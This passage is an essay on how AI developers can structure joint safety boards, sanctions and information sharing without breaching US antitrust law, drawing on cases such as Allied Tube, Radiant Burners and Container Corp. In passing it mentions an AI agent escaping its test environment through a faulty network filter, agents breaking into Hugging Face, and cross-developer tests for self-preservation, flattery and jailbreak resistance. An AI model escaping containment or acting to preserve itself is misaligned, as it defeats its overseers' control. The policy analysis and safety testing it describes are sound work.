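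A standards body that acts honestly has a much better chance in court, even if it is slow or mistaken. Consolidated Metal Products made sucker rods, the steel rods that connect the machinery at the top of an oil well to the pump at the bottom. It made each rod from three pieces, which cost less than the usual method of forging the rod as a single piece. In June 1981 it applied for the right to use the American Petroleum Institute's (API) mark of approval. The API did not grant that right until April 1983, and Consolidated sued a week later.

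In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), Judge Wisdom accepted that the delay might have been unjustified but still ruled for the API. Nobody had to buy approved rods, and Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of unapproved ones in 1981. The subcommittee that doubted the new design was made up of rod buyers, who had no motive to drive a supplier out of business. Wisdom compared the API's mark to a favourable review in *Consumer Reports*. If the API judged products badly, buyers would gradually stop relying on it.

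He also held that missing safeguards, such as the lack of an appeal, could not decide the case. A week later, in *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court gave safeguards great weight. The two decisions are compatible. Antitrust law does not require a private body to hold fair hearings, but when competitors sit on that body, good procedures help show that they did not use it against a rival. Obeying the body's rules is no defence if those rules are weak.

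AI developers can use only part of the American Petroleum Institute's defence. The institute's opinion of a product left the manufacturer free to sell it, but the parties to a safety agreement may promise to withhold a model that fails a safety evaluation. Buyers then cannot ignore a bad decision and buy the model anyway, so a court has more reason to examine who made the decision and how.

### Designing the board

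If the developers set up a board to write and apply their common tests, people outside the developers should hold most of its votes, but a bare majority may not be enough. Suppose four of the board's nine members come from developers, and halted work can resume only with a two-thirds vote. That takes six votes, and there are only five outsiders, so the four developer members can keep a rival's model off the market. They could not do so if developers held only three seats, because the six outsiders could then approve the work themselves. Drafters should therefore count the votes needed to block a decision as well as those needed to make one.

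*Consolidated Metal* suggests giving some of the outside seats to customers, such as hospitals or banks, who want models that are safe and available. A board of outsiders has less expertise and may adopt a test that engineers know to be useless, so developers should be able to advise it without voting.

Recusal rules need to cover more than a member's own employer. Hardin's insurance company belonged to a conglomerate that bought M&M within the year. In AI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so an expert who holds Google shares has an interest in Anthropic's results. Members should disclose such holdings, and nobody should answer a question they helped write. But strict recusal might disqualify most people who understand frontier models. Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, thinks interested members can serve ethically if the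 committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. A workable compromise would let interested experts help write a general test but exclude them from judging any particular model.

If three developers each give the board $10 million a year, a developer that fails a test can threaten to withdraw a third of the board's budget. The developers could prevent this by paying three years' contributions in advance into a fund that none of them controls. In court, this arrangement would support the claim that the board decided on the merits. But the developers would lose an easy way to discipline a board that wasted their money.

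The board should publish its criteria before it tests anything and give reasons afterwards, as ASME learned to do. The reasons may have to omit some details, because full publication could help attackers exploit a model. A sixty-day comment period lets customers and smaller developers object to a draft test before it binds anyone. But sixty days is a long time in AI, so the board may need the power to adopt an urgent test at once, provided the test expires unless the board confirms it after hearing comments.

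An appeal is useful only if the panel can consider more than whether anyone broke the rules. The NFPA's board considered only whether the steel companies had broken a rule, and it missed the real problem. An appeal panel should be able to reconsider the technical evidence and examine any sign of bias. The agreement must also specify whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. Keeping it off protects the public if the original decision was right, but harms buyers and the developer if it was wrong, so the panel should have a short deadline.

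Antitrust lawyers should approve agendas and attend meetings, where they can stop a conversation about testing from turning into one about launch dates. Their presence gives no immunity from antitrust liability, and it makes engineers more guarded.

The most valuable protection is to let each developer decide whether to release its own model. In the strongest version of this protection, the board only publishes an opinion, as the API did, and the developer may release a model that failed. This greatly lowers the legal risk, but a reckless developer can ignore the board and accept the bad publicity. If the parties want a binding test, they can at least leave each developer free to decide when, how and at what price to release a model that has passed.

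### Existing bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded by four large developers, would be a poor choice to decide whether a competitor may release a model, because developers control it. Its founders announced in 2023 that membership was for organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, and that an executive board would lead the work with a charter and funding arranged by the companies. They also planned an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but advisers have no vote. This arrangement is suitable for joint research, a shared vocabulary, and the information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members later signed.

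Recognised standards bodies have stricter rules. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards, including ASME and the NFPA. Under its *Essential Requirements*, they must prevent any one interest from dominating, answer objections and hear appeals. The NFPA also now requires people to have been members for 180 days before they vote at its technical meeting, which makes it harder for one side to recruit members just to win a vote.

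Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests frontier models, is independent in that it belongs to no developer, but it needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased systems.

| | Frontier Model Forum | ANSI-accredited body | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member developers | A balanced committee; on safety standards, usually no more than one-third from any one interest group | Its own staff |
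| Who pays | Member developers | Varies; often sales of standards and membership fees | Donors; developers have supplied free model access and computing credits |
| Outsiders' role | Advice | Public comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, and appeals | METR is itself the outsider |
| Best suited to | Joint research | Writing a common test | Applying the test |

No single body in the table does everything a safety agreement needs, so developers could ask an accredited body to write the test and an evaluator such as METR to run it. This split would also keep the people who set the pass mark from knowing in advance whose model will fail. An accredited body can take years to agree on a standard, so developers would probably need an interim test.

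### Embedded evaluators

The commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 would place evaluators inside both companies. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei proposed that evaluators check that the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen, and assess how its models behave. He named METR as an example of such an evaluator.

Evaluators who report on one company's compliance with its own policy do not restrict competition, and they may reassure customers. The antitrust risk begins when a finding at one developer requires another to stop.

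Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the evaluators' access but not their powers. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot remove him, whereas an embedded evaluator is there because the developer agreed. His independence depends on his contract, especially on who may end it and whether he can publish a finding that the developer dislikes. A fixed term and a right to publish after a short security review would protect him better than a general promise of openness.

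### Where independence fails

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the hardest weakness to remove. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. The requirement may have been reasonable, but a plaintiff could question whether an evaluator would have written the same report if it did not also need access to the next model.

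Fees can influence even public regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision as its federal regulator in 2007. That office depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. If AI developers could choose their own evaluators, they might likewise look for the most lenient ones. The agreement could prevent this by having the board assign evaluators.

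Former employees of a developer may not be disinterested, since they may still own shares or hope to go back. But few people learn to test frontier models without having worked for a developer or alongside one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Making former employees wait two years before judging their old employer's models would help, but in AI, their experience would be out of date by then. Requiring them to sell their shares would let the board keep more expertise.

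A plaintiff might also object that many safety experts want AI development to slow down. That view is a belief rather than an economic interest in restricting competition, which was the concern in *Allied Tube*. But the board's decisions would be harder to present as objective if every expert on it held the same view, so appointing some who doubt the danger would help.

Independent people can also adopt a biased standard without noticing. Several developers already publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the board copied one developer's, that developer would already have the necessary tests and staff, while its rivals would have to rebuild theirs. The API's specification for sucker rods had barely changed since 1927, when manufacturers forged rods in one piece, and the API took well over a year to write one for the three-piece design. The board should describe the result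 a safeguard must achieve, such as resisting a stated kind of attack, and let developers choose how to achieve it.

M&M deliberately used its position this way. An internal recommendation from 1973 praised James's skill in persuading code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and linked this to a market share of more than 70%. A similar email from an AI developer would be very damaging in court, no matter who sat on the board.

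### Experts cannot rescue an output limit

Suppose three developers appoint three professors, none of whom owns any shares, to decide how many models each company may release in a year. Even if the professors are completely impartial, the developers have still agreed to restrict their output. A court applying the per se rule would not hear evidence of the professors' independence, and Holland & Knight doubts that even a very strong safety reason could justify a naked restraint.

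The passage in *Allied Tube* does not help these developers because it concerns expert judgments about a product's merits, such as whether plastic conduit is dangerous in a fire. A rule limiting each company to two model releases a year involves no judgment about any particular model.

The case is harder if the experts believe that no existing test can detect a serious danger and recommend that everyone wait six months. They can publish that advice, and each developer can decide for itself whether to follow it. But if the developers have promised each other in advance to obey, they have agreed to a timed pause, even if the advice is good.

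The board's charter should therefore let it write tests, decide whether a model passes and publish its reasons, but not set release dates, numbers of models, compute limits or prices. A developer whose model has passed should need no further consent. Under these limits, the board cannot order a halt when it suspects a danger it does not yet know how to measure, and can only warn the developers, the public and the government.

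## Set membership, verification and penalties without a boycott

Developers who give a board the power to test models must also decide what happens when one of them ignores the board, and what to do about developers who never joined. If four companies slow down and a fifth carries on, the four lose customers and the public gains little safety. The four may then want to pressure the fifth, perhaps by asking a chip maker not to supply it. An agreement between competitors not to deal with another firm, or to induce others not to, is a group boycott, and courts condemn some group boycotts per se.

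### When a boycott is illegal per se

The 176 dress manufacturers in the Fashion Originators' Guild boycotted shops that sold copied designs. Justice Black described the Guild's methods in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Members registered their designs with a bureau. The Guild sent "shoppers" to look for copies in stores, ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books, and fined members who sold to blacklisted shops. It sent every manufacturer red cards naming those shops. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. Guild members sold over 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so few shops could do without them.

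The Court upheld an order to end the scheme and held that the Federal Trade Commission could refuse evidence that the scheme protected workers and consumers. The enforcement system also counted against the Guild. The Court called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals, and objected that members had to reveal the details of their business. A safety agreement with registered models, inspectors, an appeal panel and fines would look similar, so its defenders would have to show that the system served a lawful purpose.

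The U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples* (1961) is closer to AI because it concerned a safety seal. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put its seal on those that passed. It twice refused to approve a ceramic burner that, according to its maker, was safer and more efficient than approved models. In its amended complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that competing manufacturers and two gas utilities had seats on the committee that made these decisions. The utilities then allegedly refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal.

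The lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not alleged harm to the wider public, such as a fall in total burner sales. The Supreme Court reinstated it, reasoning that nobody would buy a burner they could not get gas for, and that a boycott can be illegal even if it destroys only one small firm. The company still had to prove its allegations. The Court's decision rested on the refusal to supply gas, since customers could otherwise have bought the burner without the seal.

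In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas who was not a member. It repeatedly refused to tell him why, and one of his two firms soon stopped operating. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the disconnection would ordinarily be a per se antitrust violation. A federal statute required exchanges to regulate their members, but the Court held that it did not justify the order, because the Exchange had given Silver neither notice nor a hearing.

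The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers jointly ran a wholesaler, and they expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. The Ninth Circuit held the expulsion illegal per se because there had been no hearing. The Supreme Court reversed. It said the hearing had mattered in *Silver* only because the Exchange relied on a statute. Without such a statute, holding or omitting a hearing does not change whether an expulsion is a per se violation. Pacific, which had total sales of $7.6 million, could still buy from the wholesaler at the members' price but lost its yearly rebate, most recently about $10,000.

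The Court said that in earlier per se boycotts, the boycotters had generally tried to cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers it needed, had often dominated the market, and had usually lacked a plausible argument that the boycott made the market more competitive. A boycott need not have all these features to be illegal per se, and the Court admitted that the boundaries of the category were "far from certain". But a firm that challenges its expulsion from a buying cooperative must show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete.

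A plaintiff challenging an agreement among the leading AI developers could probably show that they have market power, which Pacific never showed in its case. The developers therefore need to make sure that exclusion doesn't deprive an outsider of anything essential.

### Sanctions in order of risk

| Sanction | What the developer loses | Boycott risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a failed test | Some customers' confidence | Very low, if the result is accurate |
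| Withdrawing a certificate | A mark that buyers may value | Low, if buyers remain free to ignore it |
| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | Moderate, and higher if rivals need those benefits to compete |
| Agreed refusal by members to deal | Access to members' products, services or investment | High, with a serious danger of per se treatment |
| Pressure on cloud or chip suppliers | The means to train or run models | Highest, because it closely matches the classic per se cases |

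Even publishing safety findings can prompt an antitrust claim. In the Seventh Circuit case *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*, the burner company also accused the gas association of circulating false reports that unapproved equipment was unsafe. A board should publish the test, its conditions and the score. If a developer refuses to take the test, the board should say so without calling the model dangerous.

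Withdrawing a certificate becomes riskier if the members also control what the developer needs. In *Radiant Burners*, gas utilities could make the seal compulsory because they supplied the gas, and some AI companies are in a similar position. Google builds models and rents out computing power. Microsoft runs a large cloud business and owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Either company could decide for its own reasons to host only certified models, but if the two agreed to do so, an excluded developer could rely on *Radiant Burners*.

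Expulsion needs written grounds that apply equally to every member. Northwest said it had expelled Pacific for failing to report a change of ownership. Pacific said this was a pretext to punish it for running its own wholesale business. The Supreme Court said that such a motive "might be more troubling", but left the question to the rule of reason. A safety body would face the same accusation if it expelled a small developer for filing an incident report late after forgiving a large developer for doing the same.

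Pressure on suppliers is the most effective sanction, and its effectiveness makes it very risky legally. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop claimed that a department-store chain next door had persuaded manufacturers not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that this could be a per se violation even though customers had many other shops to choose from. A developer whose rivals cut off its supply of chips would have a stronger complaint, because few companies make them. Members who believe an outsider is building something dangerous can publish their evidence or take it to the government, but they should not organise a supply cut-off themselves.

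### Felstead's enforcement dilemma

A developer that secretly kept training during a pause could take customers from every rival that had stopped. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would prevent this are also evidence of an agreement, a conflict that Felstead calls "the real quagmire".

Each feature would supply a different part of a plaintiff's case. A signed commitment would prove the agreement that the *Buist* subscribers have to infer from public statements. Notices would show who asked whom to stop, and when. Audit records would show that output fell, and fines would show that the parties were not free to decide independently. Price-fixing cartels use similar methods because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others.

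Proof of an agreement hurts the parties only if they cannot defend the agreement. Developers who promised to run a common test before release can safely show the court their contract. If they agreed to a timed pause instead, proof of the agreement may be nearly all the plaintiff needs. Making the pause informal would not solve this, and the parties would appear to have hidden it.

Penalties may also be unenforceable when the parties most need them. The Supreme Court held in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) that courts will not enforce a promise that violates the antitrust laws. A developer that left an unlawful pause could therefore defend itself against a penalty by arguing that the contract was illegal.

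As a partial answer, the board could certify models that pass, without any member promising to buy, host or release only certified ones. This avoids a boycott and lets each developer largely decide its own output. It does not help a company that will stop only if its rivals do, because none of them has promised to stop.

Another option is to let only an independent body enforce the contracts. Each developer could pay a deposit, which would go to safety research rather than to its competitors if a breach were proven. No rival could then use a minor breach to push a competitor out. But the body would still be enforcing an agreement between competitors, and the Supreme Court held the Fashion Originators' Guild's boycott unlawful even though the Guild had tribunals. Independent enforcement is much better suited to a minimum safety standard than to a pause.

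Disclosing breaches instead of punishing them is probably the best of the three. The body would report a breach and leave customers, investors and other developers to respond separately. If the developer had advertised that it met the standard, the Federal Trade Commission and the states could also pursue it for deceiving customers, as the Commission does with companies that break their privacy promises. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs contrast collective restraint with "individual accountability", on which disclosure relies.

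Customers may not care about a public report that a developer broke its promise, and some may even prefer that developer because its model is better. During a pause, news that one company has resumed training would give the others a strong reason to resume as well, so disclosure could end the pause it was supposed to protect. A voluntary certificate and public reporting may be enough to hold developers to a common test before release. But none of these measures gives the parties to a pause both reliable assurance about their rivals and reasonable legal safety. Felstead therefore thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a pause.

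### Costs for developers outside the agreement

An agreement can hurt outsiders even if its members never refuse to deal with them. One expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

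Fixed costs are the simplest way for a safety agreement to shut out smaller developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. If other developers had to buy a comparable service to earn a certificate, one with annual sales of $100 million would have to spend twice its revenue.

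Some requirements would exclude a developer no matter how much it spent on compliance. Open-weight developers publish their models' files, so anyone can run and alter them. These developers cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model after release. A standard that required those safeguards would exclude their models, even ones without the dangerous knowledge the safeguards are meant to control. But an open-weight model with that knowledge may be harder to make safe, because users can remove its protections. The board should therefore test what a user can do with the model after altering it.

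Companies that write a standard can also choose requirements they already meet. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter aicentral, makes this criticism of the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for monitoring of models, an internal verification team, an external auditor and a board committee. According to aicentral, the signatories already had all four, while open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to add them if the accord became law. This is a reasonable warning about future legislation, but weak evidence that the accord excludes competitors now, because it is voluntary and has no penalties.

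Outsiders may gain from an agreement that binds only its members. If the leading developers delay their models, a smaller one has time to catch up. The Supreme Court held in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) that a company cannot recover damages for its competitors' conspiracy to raise their prices, since it stands to benefit. An excluded developer would have to show a loss, such as customers who insisted on a certificate it had no fair chance to obtain.

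### Project Glasswing

The dispute over Project Glasswing concerns a benefit that Anthropic gave to some companies and withheld from others. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the partners that received access for defensive work. Another 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

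Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warned that the project could be a concerted refusal to deal and possibly illegal per se. Google, also a partner, could use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller rivals waited, and CrowdStrike could gain a similar advantage in the security business. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not partners, and Singh found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She also suspected that security might be a pretext. She noted that OpenAI had once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release.

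Singh's per se argument is weak on the known facts. A company that chooses its own customers is generally acting alone, and the Supreme Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule for boycotts requires an agreement between competitors. Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself. Singh would have a much better case if Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI models, had helped keep OpenAI out.

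The head start is a more serious problem. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Northwest* that dealing with an outsider on worse terms might justify per se treatment if it put the outsider at a severe competitive disadvantage. A plaintiff would still need to prove an agreement among competitors and show that no other available model could find the same flaws.

Anthropic's public explanation addresses part of the criticism. The company said other developers would soon have similar capabilities, perhaps without the same care, and that "for cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now". It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Repairs to shared open-source software protect everyone who uses it, including companies outside the project, but they would do little for a small browser maker that wrote its own code.

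In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to 150 more partners in over 15 countries, according to insider.gr's *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos*. The new partners had to meet security requirements before receiving access. The expansion weakens the complaint that Glasswing was open only to large American companies, though a rejected applicant would still want to know which requirement it had failed.

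Singh suggested that the Justice Department review how long the exclusivity would last and what partners could do with the model. Drafters of a similar programme could set both limits in the contract. It would allow partners to use the model only to repair their systems, and would end exclusive access on a fixed date unless an independent reviewer found that wider access was still dangerous.

### Terms for joining and for staying out

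Any developer that meets published, objective conditions should be able to join a safety agreement, and existing members should have no veto. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court condemned rules that let a newspaper obstruct a local competitor's application to join a news agency. A safety body may reasonably withhold dangerous test results from an applicant until the applicant can protect them, provided the founders meet the same security conditions.

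Fees should depend on a developer's size. Suppose common testing costs $30 million a year and five developers have combined sales of $100 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $6 million. If they pay in proportion to sales, a developer with sales of $100 million pays $30,000. Large developers may resent subsidising a competitor, but they would find it harder to defend a fee that kept the competitor out.

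The pass mark should be the same for everyone, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. The board can still reduce the burden by starting with a cheap screening test and requiring the full evaluation only for models that show signs of a dangerous capability. Most small developers would then never have to pay for the full evaluation.

Developers that stay out of the agreement should be able to take the test at cost and receive the same certificate if they pass. The board should also send them urgent safety warnings and publish its general findings once the affected companies have had time to fix the problems. Security researchers often allow 90 days for this.

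If outsiders receive all of this, some developers will see little reason to join and pay. Members can keep modest advantages, as the stationers kept their rebate. They might help choose which research the body funds, or receive free staff training. Early warning of an attack is too valuable to reserve for members, because a rival that learns of it late may lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model.

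## Limit the information that developers exchange

Most safety agreements require some exchange of information, so drafters must decide what the parties may share and in what form. A rival learns little about a developer's business from a warning about an attack, but a great deal from a launch date or a schedule of training runs, even if the developer shares that information only for safety reasons. Lawyers call such information competitively sensitive, meaning that it is not public and helps rivals predict each other's conduct.

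### How an exchange can break the law

Exchanging information can create liability under section 1 in two ways. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a wider agreement, for example on prices or a slowdown. A plaintiff can also challenge the exchange itself by arguing that competitors agreed to share facts and that the sharing harmed competition, even if they agreed on nothing else.

The second kind of claim succeeded in *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. Makers asked one another what they had last charged a particular customer, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. No maker promised to charge a particular price, and prices were falling. The Supreme Court still found a violation because a maker that knew its rival's price usually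 just matched it.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court made clear that exchanges of information between competitors are not illegal per se. It wrote in a footnote that they can make markets more competitive, and that their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges of current prices pose the greatest danger to competition.

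The federal appeals court in New York applied these factors in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies, with 80% to 90% of the industry's revenue, had shared details of what they paid their professional staff. The court looked at how concentrated the market was, how current and specific the information was, and whether the public could see it. All four factors counted against the companies. They had allegedly shared current salaries and future salary budgets, in averages that might cover as few as three firms, and had shown none of it to their employees. The court decided only that the case could proceed.

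There are fewer leading AI developers than there were oil companies, so market concentration would probably weigh more heavily against them. Developers could argue that their models differ too much for one developer's plans to guide another's, but the oil companies' jobs also differed, and the companies had matched them across firms to compare pay. A common measure of training compute could make AI models comparable in a similar way.

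Publishing information usually lowers the antitrust risk of exchanging it, because customers can use it too. But publication does not protect an announcement that only competitors can use. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines that had posted fares with future start dates in a shared computer system. It alleged that they used the postings to negotiate increases before any passenger paid them, and the airlines settled.

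### Three groups of safety information

| Antitrust risk | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usually low | Vulnerabilities, attack signatures, test methods, incident reports | The recipient can protect its systems but learns little about the sender's plans |
| Doubtful | Test results on unreleased models, details of safeguards | The recipient may learn how good a rival's next product is, or how cautious it will be |
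| High | Release dates, compute plans, training schedules, prices, customers | The recipient can decide how hard it needs to compete |

The same document can contain information from more than one group. Suppose a developer warns competitors that an AI agent escaped its test environment through a faulty network filter. If the developer adds that this happened in the third week of a training run on 100,000 chips, and that the run will finish in May, competitors can also make a good estimate of when its next model will launch. The developer can remove those details without making the warning less useful.

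Test results on an unreleased model are harder to separate from commercial information. A high score on a test of hacking ability is a reason for concern, but it also shows that the model is good at programming. Felstead points out that a competitor with access to a non-public model may be able to infer undisclosed sensitive facts. The developers can reduce this problem by exchanging tests instead of models. Each would run its rival's tests on its own unreleased model, keep the scores private, and report only faults that other developers' models might share.

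If one developer has found a better way to block requests for help with weapons, sharing the details can help everyone. But developers also compete on how strict their safeguards are. A developer may explain how its filter works, but it should not tell rivals how strict the filter will be in its next model, since they could then relax their own plans to match.

### The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity

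Companies that wanted to warn each other about cyberattacks once had similar worries. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them with the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies wrote that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They would judge it under the rule of reason, considering its purpose, the nature of the information and the likely harm to competition.

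Their main reason was that threat information is technical. A threat signature, for instance, is a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software. A company that receives one can use it to block the software but not to work out the sender's prices or output.

The agencies relied on a letter the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. The institute proposed that energy companies share best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and possibly, at a later stage, details of attacks in progress. Participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend suppliers. The Department had no objection as long as the exchange was limited to security and the institute enforced its "interdictions on price, purchasing and future product innovation discussions". The National Law Review's *DOJ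 Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014) reports that in October 2014 the Department issued its first letter on cyber information sharing since the statement.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI safety. A prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards is much like a threat signature, because a developer that receives it can test its own model and fix the fault. Mondaq makes the same comparison for model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports.

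The reasoning does not extend to talks about the pace of development. The Department approved the energy companies' exchange partly because they would not discuss future products, but developers cannot discuss when to train or release models without discussing future products. The agencies also distinguished threat signatures from output and business plans, and release dates and compute budgets belong with the latter.

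Even for technical information, developers should not rely too heavily on the statement. The agencies called their analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warned that companies might use an exchange as a cover for limiting competition. They also drew much of their framework from general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. The court decisions behind the framework still stand.

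### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust provision lets private companies exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, without violating the antitrust laws. This protects them against private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. Counsel Stack's *6 U.S.C. § 1501* defines the antitrust laws to include state laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

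The word "threat" limits what the Act covers. The U.S. Code (2020) defined a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of such a system or the information in it. Congress replaced that paragraph in 2022, but the older wording shows what the exemption was for. The July attack on Hugging Face easily fits that definition, so developers could have shared the technical details of how the agents got in. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus does not fit, because the danger is to people rather than computers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant safety research, but he would prefer an express provision.

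The exemption also does not cover talks about pace. According to the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning". This clause leaves such exchanges subject to ordinary antitrust law rather than making them illegal itself. A developer might claim that delaying a model with hacking skills mitigates a cybersecurity threat, but the Act protects the exchange of information and assistance, not a promise between competitors to sell less.

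In early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. It had first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), then renewed it in February, retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Congress extended it again briefly in September. The House of Representatives put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that lawmakers were still negotiating the package that might carry that bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

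*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites a security executive who said that some organisations stopped sharing threat information altogether when the Act lapsed in 2025. Developers can avoid such a stoppage by designing their exchange to be lawful under the rule of reason and treating the Act as extra protection. Their contract could then let ordinary vulnerability reports continue during a lapse, while counsel reviews anything less routine.

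### What developers already exchange

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and published their findings in August. OpenAI tested, among other things, how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards and how often they invented facts. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, cooperation with misuse and attempts to preserve themselves. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could run its tests.

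This exchange carried little antitrust risk. Both companies were already selling the models, so neither learned when the other would launch a new one. Customers could also read the results and use them to choose between the two companies' models. For example, on one of OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

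Felstead speculates that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared scrutiny from regulators. Protecting trade secrets would be an equally good reason, and access to a released model is much easier to arrange. But if each had tested the other's new model in June, both would have known what they would be competing with while they prepared their own launches, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later.

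In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a more lasting agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier models. Felstead describes the sharing as voluntary and notes that very few details of how it works are public.

Vulnerabilities and threats belong in the low-risk group. Capabilities of concern are more doubtful, because a developer that reports a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model also reveals how advanced its work is. The Forum has good reason to keep the reports confidential, but it could publish its rules on what members may send, who receives it and what they may do with it. Customers and courts could then see how the Forum keeps launch plans out of the reports. The private work that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed in September 2026 is also doubtful,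 because a single shared release schedule would make it far riskier.

### Verifying that a rival has slowed down

Suppose three developers promise not to start a training run above a stated size for six months. To check compliance, each would want to know how many chips the others are using, what they are using them for, and when their current runs will end. All of this information is in the high-risk group.

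The plasterboard makers in *Gypsum* also said that they needed to verify each other's offers to customers. A federal statute against price discrimination let a seller offer one customer a special price to match a competitor's offer, so the makers phoned each other to check whether the competing offers were real. The Supreme Court rejected this excuse for exchanging prices because the statute required only a good-faith belief in the competitor's offer. A seller could support that belief with the customer's documents or market data.

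Developers should therefore ask how much certainty they need and whether they can get it without hearing from each other. They can roughly estimate a rival's pace from public records of data-centre construction, statements to investors and the performance of released models. These sources would not reveal a secret training run in an existing data centre. That gives developers a better argument than the plasterboard makers had for needing private information, but it only helps if the pause itself is lawful.

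An independent intermediary could inspect each developer's records and tell the others only whether that developer had complied. This is probably the best available remedy, but even a "pass" or "fail" can reveal commercial information. If the intermediary reports a failure in March, the others learn that a larger model is coming. Monthly reports would also show roughly when the training run began. Reporting whether a model passed a safety test before its release reveals much less. The intermediary can report this after the launch, when the date is no longer secret.

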